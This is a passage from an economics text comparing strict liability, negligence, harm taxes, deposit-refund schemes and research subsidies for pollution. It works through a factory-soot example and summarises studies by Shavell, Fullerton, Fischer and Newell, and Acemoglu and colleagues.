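Courts face the same problem when they decide who should pay for accidents. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm he causes, however careful he was. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less than "due care", a standard the court sets. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules. Its distinction between an injurer's care and his level of activity matches the one between mitigation and activity.

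Under the negligence rule, a driver who takes due care never has to pay for an accident, so he drives carefully. But when deciding how far to drive, he has no reason to consider the pedestrians he may still hit, and he may go out, in Shavell's words, "on a mere whim". Strict liability makes him pay for those accidents too, so he takes the right amount of care and drives the right distance. The same applies to taxi firms. Under negligence, their fares don't include the cost of the accidents that careful drivers still have, so passengers take too many rides.

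Again with no shelters, strict liability has the same effect on the factory owner as a harm tax. A negligence rule only makes him fit whatever filter the court requires, and he then runs the factory for the full 100 hours.

| Rule | Hours (x) | Mitigation (m) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, due care of 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 | 632 |
| Negligence, due care of 0.625 | 100 | 0.625 | 875 |
| Strict liability | 64 | 0.4 | 1,280 |
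| Negligence, due care of 0.4, and a tax of 36 an hour | 64 | 0.4 | 1,280 |

The court does better by requiring 0.625 instead of the first-best 0.4. In Shavell's model, too, a court that cannot limit the activity should generally demand more care than would otherwise be efficient. He adds in a footnote that a negligence rule combined with a tax on the injurer's activity can reach the first best.

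Courts could in principle include activity in the standard of due care, but they would then have to decide how many miles each person should drive, and Shavell doubts they are competent to do this. He notes that an injurer also neglects anything else the standard leaves out. For instance, if courts don't consider how much a firm spends on research into safety technology, a negligence rule will lead the firm to spend too little.

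Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, even though it may look like the better rule. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers it a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon, since a common activity can be just as dangerous.

Strict liability also creates a problem when victims can affect the harm, because compensation weakens their reason to reduce it. Courts can partly correct this by denying payment to victims who were careless. The families would then build proper shelters to keep their claims, but they would still have no reason to hang out less washing. In his 1980 paper, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the losses and on each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right care and the right level of activity. The injurer chooses the right level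 of activity only if he pays the whole loss, and the victim does so only if she receives nothing. These conditions cannot both hold, because a liability payment goes from the injurer to the victim.

A tax avoids this because the money goes to the treasury. The owner pays £1 for each £1 of damage and the families bear the same damage themselves, so each side acts as if the whole loss were its own.

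### When the injurer cannot pay

All this assumes that the injurer can pay. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if he has too little money to pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a person treats any liability above his assets as if it were equal to them. Someone with $30,000 behaves the same way whether an accident would leave him owing $30,000 or $100,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

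Soot does its damage a little at a time, so the owner can pay for it weekly, but a fire can do more damage at once than he can pay for. Suppose a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of a fire that would do £1,000,000 of damage to the street, and a sprinkler system costing £5,000 a year would halve that chance. The sprinklers would prevent £10,000 of expected damage a year, so they are worth buying. But an owner with only £100,000 can lose no more than that, so he doesn't buy them, because they would save him only 1 per cent of £100,000, or £1,000, a year.

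He may also stay in business when he shouldn't. If the factory earns £8,000 a year, that covers the £2,000 a year he expects to lose to fire, but not the £20,000 he and the street expect to lose together. Even with sprinklers, the remaining expected losses and the cost of the sprinklers would total £15,000 a year.

Shavell found that a negligence rule suffers less from this problem, because an injurer who takes due care isn't liable. If a court counts sprinklers as due care, buying them saves the owner 2 per cent of his assets, so he buys them once he has more than £250,000. Under strict liability they save him only 1 per cent, so he needs more than £500,000. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell treated care as effort and not as money, and that this affects which rule leads to more care. Some injurers may take too much care, though according to *When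 Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* this can't happen where precautions reduce the size of the harm but not its probability.

Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve the problem, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. If the law made the factory owner insure, he would at least face the full cost of running the factory. Whether he also bought sprinklers would depend on whether the insurer lowered his premium for them. An insurer can easily check for sprinklers, but it may not know how well the night watchman does his job.

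Victims do go unpaid. Che and Spier describe New York City in the 1990s, when accidents involving taxis and hired cars rose by 41 per cent. Many victims, often bystanders on the pavement, won their cases but could not collect the money. The figures don't show that the drivers' lack of assets caused the rise.

An injurer can also escape payment because nobody identifies him. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish this problem from insolvency. The remedies differ. If inspectors trace only half of all spills to a culprit, the government can double the charge for those they do trace, but doubling the charge has no effect on an owner who could not pay the original one.

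A harm tax collected after a fire has the same weakness as strict liability. The government could instead tax the risk each year, charging the owner £20,000 without sprinklers and £10,000 with them. He would spend £5,000 on sprinklers to save £10,000 in tax, and he would close the factory if it earned only £8,000. But to set these rates, officials would have to know that the chance of a fire is 2 per cent and that sprinklers halve it. They can estimate this for factories because many have burned down. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, they would have no record to use, and the tax could be far too high or too low.

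## Replacing a tax on harm with a tax and a subsidy

A tax on harm requires someone to measure the harm, which is often impossible. A council that taxed litter would have to catch people dropping it, and a tax on hazardous waste gives firms a reason to dump the waste secretly. A deposit on drinks bottles avoids this problem. The customer pays the deposit when buying the drink and gets it back on returning the bottle. Anyone who throws the bottle into a hedge loses the deposit, even if nobody saw it happen. *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2000) points out that this can have the same effect as a tax on dumping. Similar deposits have covered used motor oil, batteries and scrapped cars.

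A deposit also shifts the burden of proof from the council to the customer. To collect a litter tax, the council has to prove that someone dropped a bottle. With a deposit, it assumes that every bottle will become litter, which gives the customer a reason to prove otherwise. Fullerton and Wolverton (1997), in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, call this kind of charge a presumptive tax. Their two-part instrument combines it with a subsidy for whatever turns out to be clean. The two parts can differ in size and fall on different goods. For example, a government could tax all fertiliser and pay farmers who leave a strip of unused land between their fields and the nearest stream.

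### A deposit on smoke

Suppose inspectors cannot measure the soot that lands on the street, but they can count the hours the furnaces run and weigh the soot in the filter. The government charges the owner £60 an hour, as if he had no filter, and gives back £60 for every hour's worth of soot he has caught. After paying for the filter, he keeps

B(x) − 60x + 60xm − C(m)

The charge minus the refund is 60x(1 − m), which equals the harm. His profit after tax is therefore the same as under a harm tax, and he makes the same choices, x = 64 and m = 0.4. He pays £3,840 a week in charges and gets £1,536 back, so his net payment is £2,304, which equals the damage his smoke still does.

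The hourly charge was £36 when a public body bought the filter. This is consistent with the £60 charge, because an owner who catches 40 per cent of the soot gets back £24 of every £60, leaving £36.

The government still has to know that an hour of unfiltered smoke does £60 of damage, but it no longer has to find out where the smoke went. A deposit also helps when injurers cannot pay. *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) describes bonds that mining companies pay before they start digging and recover when they clean up the site. If a company goes bankrupt before cleaning up, the government already holds the money.

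### The refund without the charge

Factory owners would naturally prefer the refund without the charge. The owner would then keep

B(x) + 60xm − C(m)

Each hour now brings in an extra £60 × m, so he runs the furnaces until 100 − x + 60m = 0, or x = 100 + 60m. He improves the filter until 9,600m = 60x. Longer hours and a better filter each raise the return on the other. Both equations hold when x = 160 and m = 1.

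The last of those 160 hours costs him £60 more in coal, wages and wear than the goods bring in. He runs it anyway, because he gets £60 for catching its soot. The benefit falls to 16,000 − 12,800 = 3,200 and the filter costs 4,800, so welfare is −1,600, which is worse than the −1,000 with no policy. The neighbours' sheets are clean, but the treasury pays the owner £9,600 a week, some of it for soot he makes only to be paid for catching it.

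This happens because the refund grows with the activity. The owner has to run an hour before he can be paid for preventing its harm. Other subsidies avoid the problem. The payment for reducing harm below a fixed £6,000 kept him to 64 hours, because an extra hour of smoke reduced what he received. Fullerton and Wolverton (2003) similarly distinguish paying a firm to pollute less, which makes pollution more expensive, from subsidising its clean inputs, which makes production cheaper. A payment of £3,840 times m, whatever his hours, would prevent the expansion but wouldn't reduce his hours. He would choose m = 0.4 and stay at 100 hours, and welfare would be 632.

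Economists have often recommended a subsidy alone where pollution was too hard to tax. *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* (Fullerton and Mohr, 2002) takes three such proposals and adds a tax on the firm's product to each. One comes from a 1987 model of toxic waste in which 10,000 firms either pay $30 a barrel for legal disposal or dump their waste and risk a fine. The firms that dump are the ones that are harder to catch.

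| Policy | Barrels dumped illegally | All waste (barrels) | Gain over no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,241 | 10,841 | 0 |
| Legal disposal subsidised by 34.9% | 1,307 | 15,685 | $155,000 |
| Same subsidy, with a 110% tax on output | 623 | 7,470 | $347,000 |
| 64.3% subsidy, with a 180% tax on output | 0 | 10,004 | $514,000 |

The subsidy alone reduces dumping by 42 per cent but increases total waste by 45 per cent. Even legal waste does some harm, so the government has to keep the subsidy moderate. Once the output tax holds total waste down, the government can raise the subsidy until nobody dumps. The policy in the last row has the same outcome as the best possible tax on dumping itself. Few governments would levy a tax of 180 per cent, though, and Fullerton and Mohr say there is no reason to expect similar figures elsewhere.

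Another of the three proposals was government help with pollution-control technology. Such help can increase total pollution if output grows by a larger percentage than pollution per unit falls. If a subsidy cuts soot per hour by 10 per cent but leads factories to run 15 per cent longer, total soot rises by 3.5 per cent. Whether this is a serious risk depends on how much pollution control costs. In US data for 1994, makers of petroleum and coal products spent about 2 cents on it for every dollar of output, and makers of stone, clay and glass products spent about a tenth of that. A subsidy for such a small cost would hardly affect how much they produce.

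### Taxing the product and subsidising the clean inputs

In the factory example, inspectors could weigh what the filter had caught, but sometimes there is nothing to weigh. Fullerton and Mohr also consider deforestation, where a farmer can fell trees and leave no record that they existed. Officials can still see what he buys to grow his crop and what he sells, and they can use those transactions to reproduce the effect of a tax on felling.

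Let p be what it costs the farmer to clear a plot of forest, and let τ be the ideal tax on each plot, equal to the harm to everyone else. He sells crops worth R, spends K on labour, seed and tools, and clears d plots. With the ideal tax, his profit would be

R − K − (p + τ)d

Suppose the government instead taxes his sales at the rate s and pays the same share, s, of his spending on labour, seed and tools. He pays for the clearing himself, so his profit is

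(1 − s)R − (1 − s)K − pd

Now set s = τ/(p + τ). Then 1 − s is p/(p + τ), and his profit becomes

p/(p + τ) × [R − K − (p + τ)d]

The expression in brackets is his profit under the ideal tax. Multiplying every plan's profit by the same fraction does not change which plan is best, so he grows the same crop in the same way and clears the same number of plots.

If clearing costs £4 a plot and the harm is £1, the rate is 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent, for both the tax and the subsidy. Suppose the farmer is choosing between two plans:

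| | Clear 60 plots | Clear 100 plots |
|---|---|---|
| Crop sales | £1,000 | £1,200 |
| Labour, seed and tools | £500 | £520 |
| Profit with no policy | £260 | £280 |
| Profit with a tax of £1 a plot | £200 | £180 |
| Profit with the 20% tax and 20% subsidy | £160 | £144 |
| Profit with the 20% subsidy alone | £360 | £384 |

He clears 100 plots with no policy or with the subsidy alone, and 60 under either the ideal tax or the two-part instrument. His profit under the two-part instrument is four-fifths of his profit under the ideal tax.

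A tax on felling would reduce it in two ways. It makes clearing more expensive compared with labour and tools, so the farmer gets more out of each plot, and it makes the crop more expensive, so people buy less of it. Fullerton and Wolverton call these the substitution effect and the output effect. The subsidy produces the substitution effect but makes the crop cheaper, and the tax on sales corrects that. Fullerton and Wolverton state the two rates as amounts per unit, but as percentages both equal τ/(p + τ) when the clean inputs are otherwise untaxed.

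### What the two-part instrument needs

The subsidy has to cover every clean input. If it covers labour and seed but not tools, the farmer buys too few tools. Clean inputs also include his own time and land, and anything else he could have used profitably elsewhere. If the subsidy leaves these out, he might give up farming at a profit of £160 when he would have stayed for £200. The subsidy must also exclude the work of felling, since subsidising it would make the harm cheaper. An official who sees only a wage bill may struggle to separate felling from sowing.

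The dirty input also has to cost the farmer something. As p falls, the rate of both the tax and the subsidy rises. If clearing a plot costs 10 pence and does £1 of harm, the rate is about 91 per cent. If clearing costs nothing, the rate is 100 per cent, so the government takes all his sales and pays all his bills, and he makes nothing whichever plan he chooses. Smoke is close to this case, because sending it up a chimney is free. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, mention a similar problem with pollution-control equipment in cars. If the driver gets no private benefit from the equipment, the best subsidy covers its whole cost, and they suggest that requiring it might work better.

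Where one product creates several kinds of waste, the government needs more than two rates. Suppose a chemical does £5 of damage if a firm dumps it, £1 if the firm buries it in a proper landfill, and none if the firm recycles it. The government can charge £5 when the firm buys the chemical, then return £4 for landfill and £5 for recycling. Fullerton and Wolverton describe such a plan in their 2003 paper, which also lists cases where the method works badly. Farmers don't pay a tax on sales for crops they eat themselves. A tax on a product can't vary with the time and place of the pollution, which matters for ozone. Firms that use different production methods may need different subsidies even when their pollution is equally harmful.

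The two-part instrument may also be slower to encourage new ideas. Under a harm tax, an inventor knows any device that reduces harm will save its users money. A government can't list a device for subsidy before it exists, so the inventor has to trust that officials will add it later and at the right rate.

### How much of the gain it achieves for cars

Car exhaust is a good test because the ideal tax is hard to collect. Measuring a car's emissions per mile once a year and taxing that figure multiplied by the miles driven would come close to the ideal, but owners could wind back their odometers. A petrol tax that varied with the car being filled would encourage people to buy fuel for a clean car and siphon it into a dirty one.

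Fullerton and West simulated what simpler taxes and subsidies could achieve. They used data on 1,261 drivers and their cars from a 1994 survey of American household spending, and estimated each car's emissions and fuel use from tests of 342 vehicles in California. For each combination of policies, they searched for the rates that gave the highest welfare. One policy was a subsidy for "newness", which paid more to owners of newer cars because those are usually cleaner.

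| Policy | Share of the ideal tax's gain | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal tax on emissions | 100% | 42.7% |
| Petrol tax with subsidies for newness and engine size | 71% | 32.1% |
| Petrol tax with a subsidy for newness | 71% | 32.1% |
| Petrol tax alone | 62% | 28.8% |
| Subsidy for newness alone | 20% | 9.7% |
| Subsidy for engine size alone | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The best combination includes a subsidy for large engines because they burn more petrol per mile, so under a petrol tax their owners pay more for each mile and drive less. The effect is so small that a government could ignore it. The useful combination is a petrol tax of about 27 cents a gallon and a subsidy for newer vehicles.

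The subsidy for newness, when used alone, increases driving only slightly, from an average of 3,686 miles a quarter to 3,697. It performs poorly mainly because it gives nobody a reason to drive less.

Taxes set at the same rates for everyone cannot achieve the remaining 29 per cent of the gain, because drivers differ. The ideal tax falls hardest on people who drive dirty cars a long way. Under it, the average driver travels 2,850 miles a quarter, against about 2,700 under the petrol tax and newness subsidy, yet emissions fall by more. To match it with taxes on petrol, engines and age, the government would need separate rates for each driver.

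Setting the wrong rates can also cancel the benefit of adding a second instrument. Fullerton and West tested the rates a government would choose if it assumed that everyone drove the same distance in the same average car. At those rates, all three instruments together achieved only 61.5 per cent of the ideal gain, slightly less than a well-set petrol tax alone.

The second-best combination of a petrol tax and a newness subsidy may still be a better choice than the ideal tax once administration costs are included. The ideal tax is worth $12.49 per driver each quarter and the combination about $8.92, so measuring every car's emissions is worthwhile only if it adds less than about $3.57 per driver each quarter to the cost of running the policy.

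These simulations probably overstate how well the simpler policies perform. They assume that all cars of the same age and engine size emit the same amount per mile. Real emissions also depend on maintenance and driving style, and Fullerton and West cite a finding that aggressive driving can raise carbon monoxide emissions almost twentyfold. Fullerton and West also chose the damage per gram so that the best petrol tax would be close to the existing one. Halving the damage changed the results only slightly, lowering the three-part combination's share from 71 to 67 per cent.

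Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found a much less favourable result for petrol taxes in California, where even the best uniform tax removes less than a third of the loss from car pollution. They attribute this to differences in how much harm cars do and how strongly drivers respond to fuel prices. The tax on hours achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain in the factory example, but that example has only one factory and so none of this variation. For cars, a third looks more realistic than 62 per cent, which strengthens the case for a second instrument aimed at the dirtiest vehicles.

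### False claims and mitigation that would have happened anyway

Once the government pays for mitigation, people have a reason to claim mitigation they have not done. Suppose the factory owner has no filter but persuades inspectors that he catches all his soot. Under the deposit, his refund cancels his charge, so he runs for 100 hours and welfare is −1,000, as with no policy. If the government pays refunds without a charge, he gains £60 an hour from the same lie. He then runs for 160 hours and does £9,600 of damage, and welfare falls to −6,400.

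A deposit limits the loss because a cheat can get back only what he has paid in. This protection fails if people can claim refunds on things that never carried a deposit. The owner could bring in soot from the workshop next door and have inspectors weigh it as his own. Fullerton and Wolverton warn that a generous subsidy for proper disposal may lead people to steal waste from others, or even to create it. Trade is a similar problem, since the government has to collect the deposit on imports and may have to return it on exports. Fullerton and Wolverton suggest that the instrument may work best where nobody receives cash, as when a council uses its sales tax to pay for free rubbish collection. Households then have little reason to dump their rubbish and nothing to gain by taking a neighbour's.

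Where the government does pay cash, it needs to check claims and punish false ones. If inspectors check one claim in ten and anyone caught cheating loses the refund, a false claim for £100 is still profitable on average unless the fine is at least £900.

People can also truthfully claim a subsidy for something they would have done anyway. *The Trouble with Green Subsidies* (Sallee, 2024) examines subsidies for clean products that governments use in place of taxes on dirty ones. The value of these subsidies depends on what buyers would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Some people would have bought an electric car without the subsidy, so paying them achieves nothing. Sallee expects the problem to grow as a product becomes common, because a larger share of the money then goes to such people.

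Even buyers who respond to a subsidy may replace very different things. A plug-in hybrid may merit a larger subsidy than a fully electric car, even though it emits more, if its buyers would otherwise have chosen especially dirty cars. Sallee quotes an official US estimate that an extra megawatt-hour of renewable electricity avoids 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide in California and 0.71 tons in the Midwest. Yet the federal subsidies he examined did not vary by location.

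Paying for mitigation that would have happened anyway can increase the harm as well as waste money. Suppose the furnaces come with a free built-in filter that always catches 40 per cent of the soot. With no policy, the owner runs for 100 hours and does £3,600 of damage. If the government pays him £60 for every hour's worth of soot he catches, he receives £24 per hour of running for a filter he already had. He runs for 124 hours, and the damage rises to £4,464. Under the deposit, he gets the same refund but first pays £60 per hour. Each hour then costs him £36, which equals the harm it does, and he runs for 64 hours. The government doesn't need to know whether he would have had the filter anyway, because the refund only reduces his charge to the harm he actually does.

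Payments for reducing harm below a baseline avoid the expansion but give people a reason to inflate the baseline. Sallee notes this problem in schemes that pay for emissions reductions. If the owner hears that next year's baseline will be this year's damage, he can run the furnaces for 110 hours a week instead of 100. He loses £50 a week in profit this year, but his payment rises by £600 a week for as long as the scheme lasts.

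## When mitigation is shared knowledge

A deposit or a harm tax encourages the factory owner to put a filter on his own chimney because he gets the whole saving. But if he pays an engineer and she finds a cleaner way of burning coal, every other factory can use it too, and their tax bills fall along with his. Economists call the benefit to the other factories a spillover, because they did not pay for the research.

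Knowledge is a public good, so an industry can do far too little research even when every firm pays a harm tax equal to the damage it does.

### Ten factories and one method

Suppose ten identical factories replace the single one. Each earns 100xᵢ − 5xᵢ² from running xᵢ hours a week, so together they earn the same 100x − x²/2 as before from a total of x hours. Mitigation, m, is now the share of the soot that the best known method of burning coal prevents, and all ten firms can use that method for free. Research costs £4,800m² a week, as the filter did, so the marginal cost of mitigation is £9,600m. The government charges each firm £1 for every £1 of harm it does.

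A better method saves the ten firms 60x between them. But each firm runs only a tenth of the hours, so it saves only 6x, and it won't pay more than that. Research therefore stops at

9,600m = 6x

when it should continue to 9,600m = 60x. The tax still leads the firms to run the right number of hours for whatever method they have, which is x = 40 + 60m. Solving the two equations gives x of about 41.6 and m of about 0.026. Welfare is about 860, which is only 60 more than the firms would achieve with no research at all and 420 less than the first-best.

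If the government also pays 90 per cent of the cost of research, the next improvement costs a firm only 960m, so firms continue research until 960m = 6x. This is the condition for the first-best, and the firms choose x = 64 and m = 0.4. The government pays about £691 of the £768 weekly research cost.

| Policy | Hours (x) | Mitigation (m) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm tax of £1 per £1 of harm | 41.6 | 0.026 | 860 |
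| Harm tax of £1.10 per £1 of harm | 35.6 | 0.024 | 840 |
| 90% research subsidy, no tax | 100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Harm tax of £1 and 90% research subsidy | 64 | 0.4 | 1,280 |

Raising the tax to encourage more research makes matters worse here. At £1.10, the firms pay more for each ton of soot, but they also run for fewer hours. They therefore have less soot to save tax on, and they do slightly less research than before. The best rate without a subsidy is just under £1.

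The subsidy also achieves nothing without the tax. A firm that pays no tax on its soot saves nothing by producing less of it, so it won't pay even a tenth of the cost of finding out how. The government would have to pay for all the research and then persuade the firms to use the results.

The right subsidy depends on how much of the benefit a firm gets from its own research. Suppose the next piece of research is worth V to everyone together, the firm that pays for it gets a share ρ of that, and the government pays a share s of the cost. The firm continues until (1 − s) × cost = ρV. It should continue until cost = V, so the subsidy should be

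s = 1 − ρ

Each of the ten firms gets a tenth of the benefit, so the subsidy is 90 per cent. With a hundred equal firms it would be 99 per cent, and with a single firm it would be zero.

The tax rate needs no adjustment for spillovers. Nikula (2020), in *Instrument choice in the case of multiple externalities*, models an industry in which early users of a green technology make it cheaper for other firms. The best tax on emissions still equals the marginal damage the government expects from them. Only the early users get a subsidy, because the other firms already have enough reason to adopt the technology once it is cheaper.

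### Two market failures in climate policy

These ideas have been tested mainly on climate change. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) argues for combining a carbon price with support for research because there are two separate problems. Polluters don't pay for the damage they do to the climate, and a company that invents a better solar panel cannot collect everything the invention is worth to other people. Both problems affect clean technology, because customers won't pay extra for clean energy while pollution is free, and the inventor gets only part of what they do pay.

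A carbon price encourages research as well as reducing emissions, because it raises what a clean invention can earn. The inventor still gets only part of the return, but as Jaffe and colleagues point out, part of a large return is a better incentive than part of a small one. Similarly, the ten firms do some research under the harm tax and none without it.

Spillovers can also come from using a technology. A household that installs an unfamiliar heating system shows its neighbours whether it works, and a manufacturer that learns to build the system more cheaply may teach its competitors to do the same. Both are reasons to subsidise early buyers as well as researchers. Investors add to the shortage of research because they cannot judge an invention as well as its inventor can, and so demand a high return before funding it.

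In theory, firms could also do too much research, because part of what a firm gains from it may be business taken from a rival, which is no gain to society. Jaffe and colleagues cite evidence that spillovers outweigh this effect, and that research earns society considerably more than it earns the firm that pays for it.

### Six policies for US electricity

Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, quantify the problem with a model of the American electricity industry. Coal, gas and renewable generators compete to sell electricity, while nuclear and hydroelectric output stays fixed. The model has a five-year first stage and a twenty-year second stage. Research and experience in the first stage make renewable energy cheaper in the second. A firm captures half the return on its own research, a figure based on studies in which the return to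 society is roughly twice the private return.

They began with a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, which cut emissions by 4.8 per cent. They calculated how strong each of five other policies would have to be to achieve the same cut, and what it would cost producers, consumers and taxpayers together. The costs below leave out the climate benefit, which is the same in every row.

| Policy | Setting needed | Cost per year | Extra cost over the best combination |
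|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | $7 per ton | $0.24 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | Tightens slightly over time | $0.33 billion | $0.37 billion |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 0.8 cents per kWh | $0.38 billion | $0.42 billion |
| Required share of renewables | 6.0%, rising to 9.6% | $0.48 billion | $0.52 billion |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 1.4 cents per kWh | $0.58 billion | $0.62 billion |
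| Subsidy for renewables research | 88% of cost | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Best combination | $4.50 per ton, 50% research subsidy, 0.3 cents per kWh for renewables | Gain of $0.04 billion | – |

The best combination has three parts, one for each problem in the model: emissions, research that other firms can copy, and experience that other firms can learn from. The research subsidy of 50 per cent follows from the rule s = 1 − ρ. With both subsidies in place, the emissions price needed for the same cut in emissions is 36 per cent lower. The package's benefits exceed its costs, even before counting any benefit to the climate, because research was worth subsidising anyway.

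The research subsidy does very badly on its own. It gives nobody a reason to use less electricity or to replace coal with gas. Because it has almost no effect until the new technology arrives, emissions fall by only 0.4 per cent in the first stage and have to fall by 5.9 per cent in the second. The subsidy therefore has to make renewables so cheap that they displace fossil fuels without other help, which requires research spending to rise to about 41 times its original level.

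### Why a carbon tax alone may have to be very high

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) gives research a much larger role. In their model, the economy uses both clean and dirty inputs, and each scientist chooses which to improve. Dirty technology starts out ahead and has the larger market, so improving it is more profitable. Each improvement increases its lead, which makes it the more profitable choice for the next scientist too. Without intervention, all the research goes into dirty technology and the environment eventually collapses.

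Scientists also build on each other's work. Someone who improves a wind turbine today makes the next improvement more valuable. She has no reason to count that benefit, because her patent lasts only one period and someone else will profit from the next design. The government can correct this with a subsidy for clean research and use a carbon tax to control today's emissions.

If the government has only the carbon tax, it has to use the tax for both purposes. It can redirect scientists only by shrinking the market for dirty inputs, which means cutting production now, while clean technology is still poor. If the best policy needs a subsidy to put every scientist to work on clean technology from the start, the tax has to be higher without that subsidy than with it. In one of the paper's numerical cases, it has to start 40 times higher. In that case, clean inputs replace dirty ones very easily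 and the best carbon tax is very low to begin with, so the increase is less alarming than it sounds.

The welfare losses are a better guide than the tax rates. Acemoglu and colleagues measure these losses relative to the best policy and express them as a permanent percentage cut in consumption.

| How easily clean inputs replace dirty ones | Loss at a discount rate of 0.1% | Loss at a discount rate of 1.5% |
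|---|---|---|
| Very easily (elasticity of 10) | 1.02% | 1.66% |
| Less easily (elasticity of 3) | 1.92% | 3.15% |

The loss is greater at the higher discount rate because the very high tax does its damage in the early years, which that rate weights more heavily. Acemoglu and colleagues say that relying on the tax alone typically causes a smaller loss than delaying the whole policy, but their figures support this only at the lower discount rate. At the higher rate of 1.5 per cent, even a 30-year delay reduces consumption by less than 1 per cent.

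These figures come from what they call a simple quantitative example, and they chose the elasticities without estimating them. They also set each period at five years, so an inventor's patent lasts only that long, which probably makes the spillover larger than it is in practice. Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), in *The environment and directed technical change*, object that the model's numerical results do not support its optimistic conclusion about ambitious climate policy.

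A later model, in *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), has a firmer basis in data because it was estimated from detailed records of the US energy sector. Again, the best policy relies heavily on both taxes and subsidies. According to MIT News, using only a carbon tax would cost the equivalent of 1.9 per cent of consumption a year. This is within the range of the earlier examples.

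Whether a higher tax encourages research depends on what the research is for. A carbon tax expands the market for solar panels, because customers who give up coal need another source of energy. But a cleaner way of burning coal is worth less as people burn less coal, which is why a higher tax did nothing for the ten factories' research. Acemoglu and colleagues' 2012 paper includes a similar case, in which research reduces the pollution from existing machines. The research subsidy then has to be permanent, because clean technology never takes over the market, and it slows growth by drawing scientists away from making the machines more productive.

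### How much of the work the carbon price does

Fischer and Newell's results also support a more sceptical view of research subsidies. On its own, their 50 per cent research subsidy produces a gain of $0.20 billion a year but cuts emissions by only 1.4 per cent. The subsidy for experience with renewables cuts them by 0.3 per cent. The target was 4.8 per cent, so most of the reduction comes from the emissions price. They conclude that giving people a reason to use technology well matters far more than how new knowledge comes about.

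They reran the comparison under eleven other sets of assumptions. The research subsidy was the most expensive policy every time, costing between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the emissions price. The two costs were closest when firms captured only a quarter of the return on their research, which is when spillovers are largest.

The ten factories fit this pattern, since the harm tax alone achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain and the research subsidy alone achieves none.

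*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and colleagues, studied patents by car makers across 80 countries and found evidence that prices alone can redirect research. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and fewer for petrol and diesel engines. But firms also tended to continue with the kind of technology they and those around them had worked on before. That tendency strengthens the case for an early push towards clean research, through either a tax or a subsidy.

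The models' results differ partly because they address different problems. Fischer and Newell consider a small cut in emissions over 25 years, much of which companies can achieve immediately by burning gas instead of coal. They assume that fossil-fuel technology does not improve. Acemoglu and colleagues look centuries ahead, and in their model dirty technology keeps improving for as long as scientists work on it. Research matters more the further ahead a government looks and the deeper the cuts it wants. Fischer and Newell say that research policy probably matters more for breakthroughs, which their model does not cover.

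*Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector* later extends their model to include more kinds of renewable technology and investment in energy efficiency. The results support correcting the market failures in research alongside a carbon price, but give less support to ambitious targets and subsidies for renewable energy.

The strongest argument for relying on research is that today's government cannot guarantee future carbon prices. A company deciding whether to spend ten years developing a technology cares about the carbon price at the end of those ten years, but a future government may not want a high price once the research has succeeded and clean energy is cheap. A subsidy avoids this problem because the company receives the money while it does the work. Fischer and Newell acknowledge that a promise of a high future price may not be credible, but reply that the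 best combination of policies needs only a modest one.

If a government refuses to tax emissions, subsidising clean research may still be better than doing nothing. Jaffe and colleagues accept this but warn that research support becomes expensive when it replaces a carbon price. It is a second-best policy, and Fischer and Newell's figures suggest that it may be much worse than a carbon price.

### When patents can replace the subsidy

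A patent lets an inventor charge others for using her method, which turns some of the spillover into income. In the best case, this makes the subsidy unnecessary. Suppose an outside inventor patents the method for burning coal and offers each of the ten firms a licence for a flat weekly fee. With m = 0.4, the licence is worth £124.80 a week to each firm. If she can charge all of that, she collects £1,248 and spends £768 on research. No other level of m would give her a higher profit, so she chooses the first-best. The harm tax is still needed, because the firms buy the licence only to reduce their tax.

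Much depends on how she charges. If she charges firms for each hour they use the method, her most profitable fee is the full tax saving on that hour. An hour then costs the firms as much as it did before the invention, so they still run for only 40 hours in total. With fewer hours to charge for, she stops her research at m = 0.25, and welfare is 1,100. In the 2012 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, inventors also charge too much for each machine, and the government needs a further subsidy to encourage people to use them.

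An inventor with a patent may also collect less than her invention is worth, because competitors may copy part of the idea or find a way round the patent, and competition may force down her price. If the inventor in the example can collect only half of what her licences are worth, she stops at an m of about 0.15, and welfare is about 1,098. A 50 per cent subsidy would then restore the first-best, compared with the 90 per cent needed without a patent.

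Acemoglu and colleagues point out that even a perfect, permanent patent would not eliminate the spillover, because later inventors would still learn from the invention and build on it. Some knowledge also has no natural customers. Their example is geoengineering, which could help the environment recover faster but would benefit everyone whether or not they paid, so no private researcher would work on it without public money.

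### When firms can do the research together

The ten firms could instead set up a joint research body and each pay a tenth of its costs. An improvement would then cost each firm 960m and save it 6x, as under the 90 per cent subsidy, so all ten would vote for m = 0.4. Each would keep £128 a week after tax and research costs, compared with about £86 if they acted separately.

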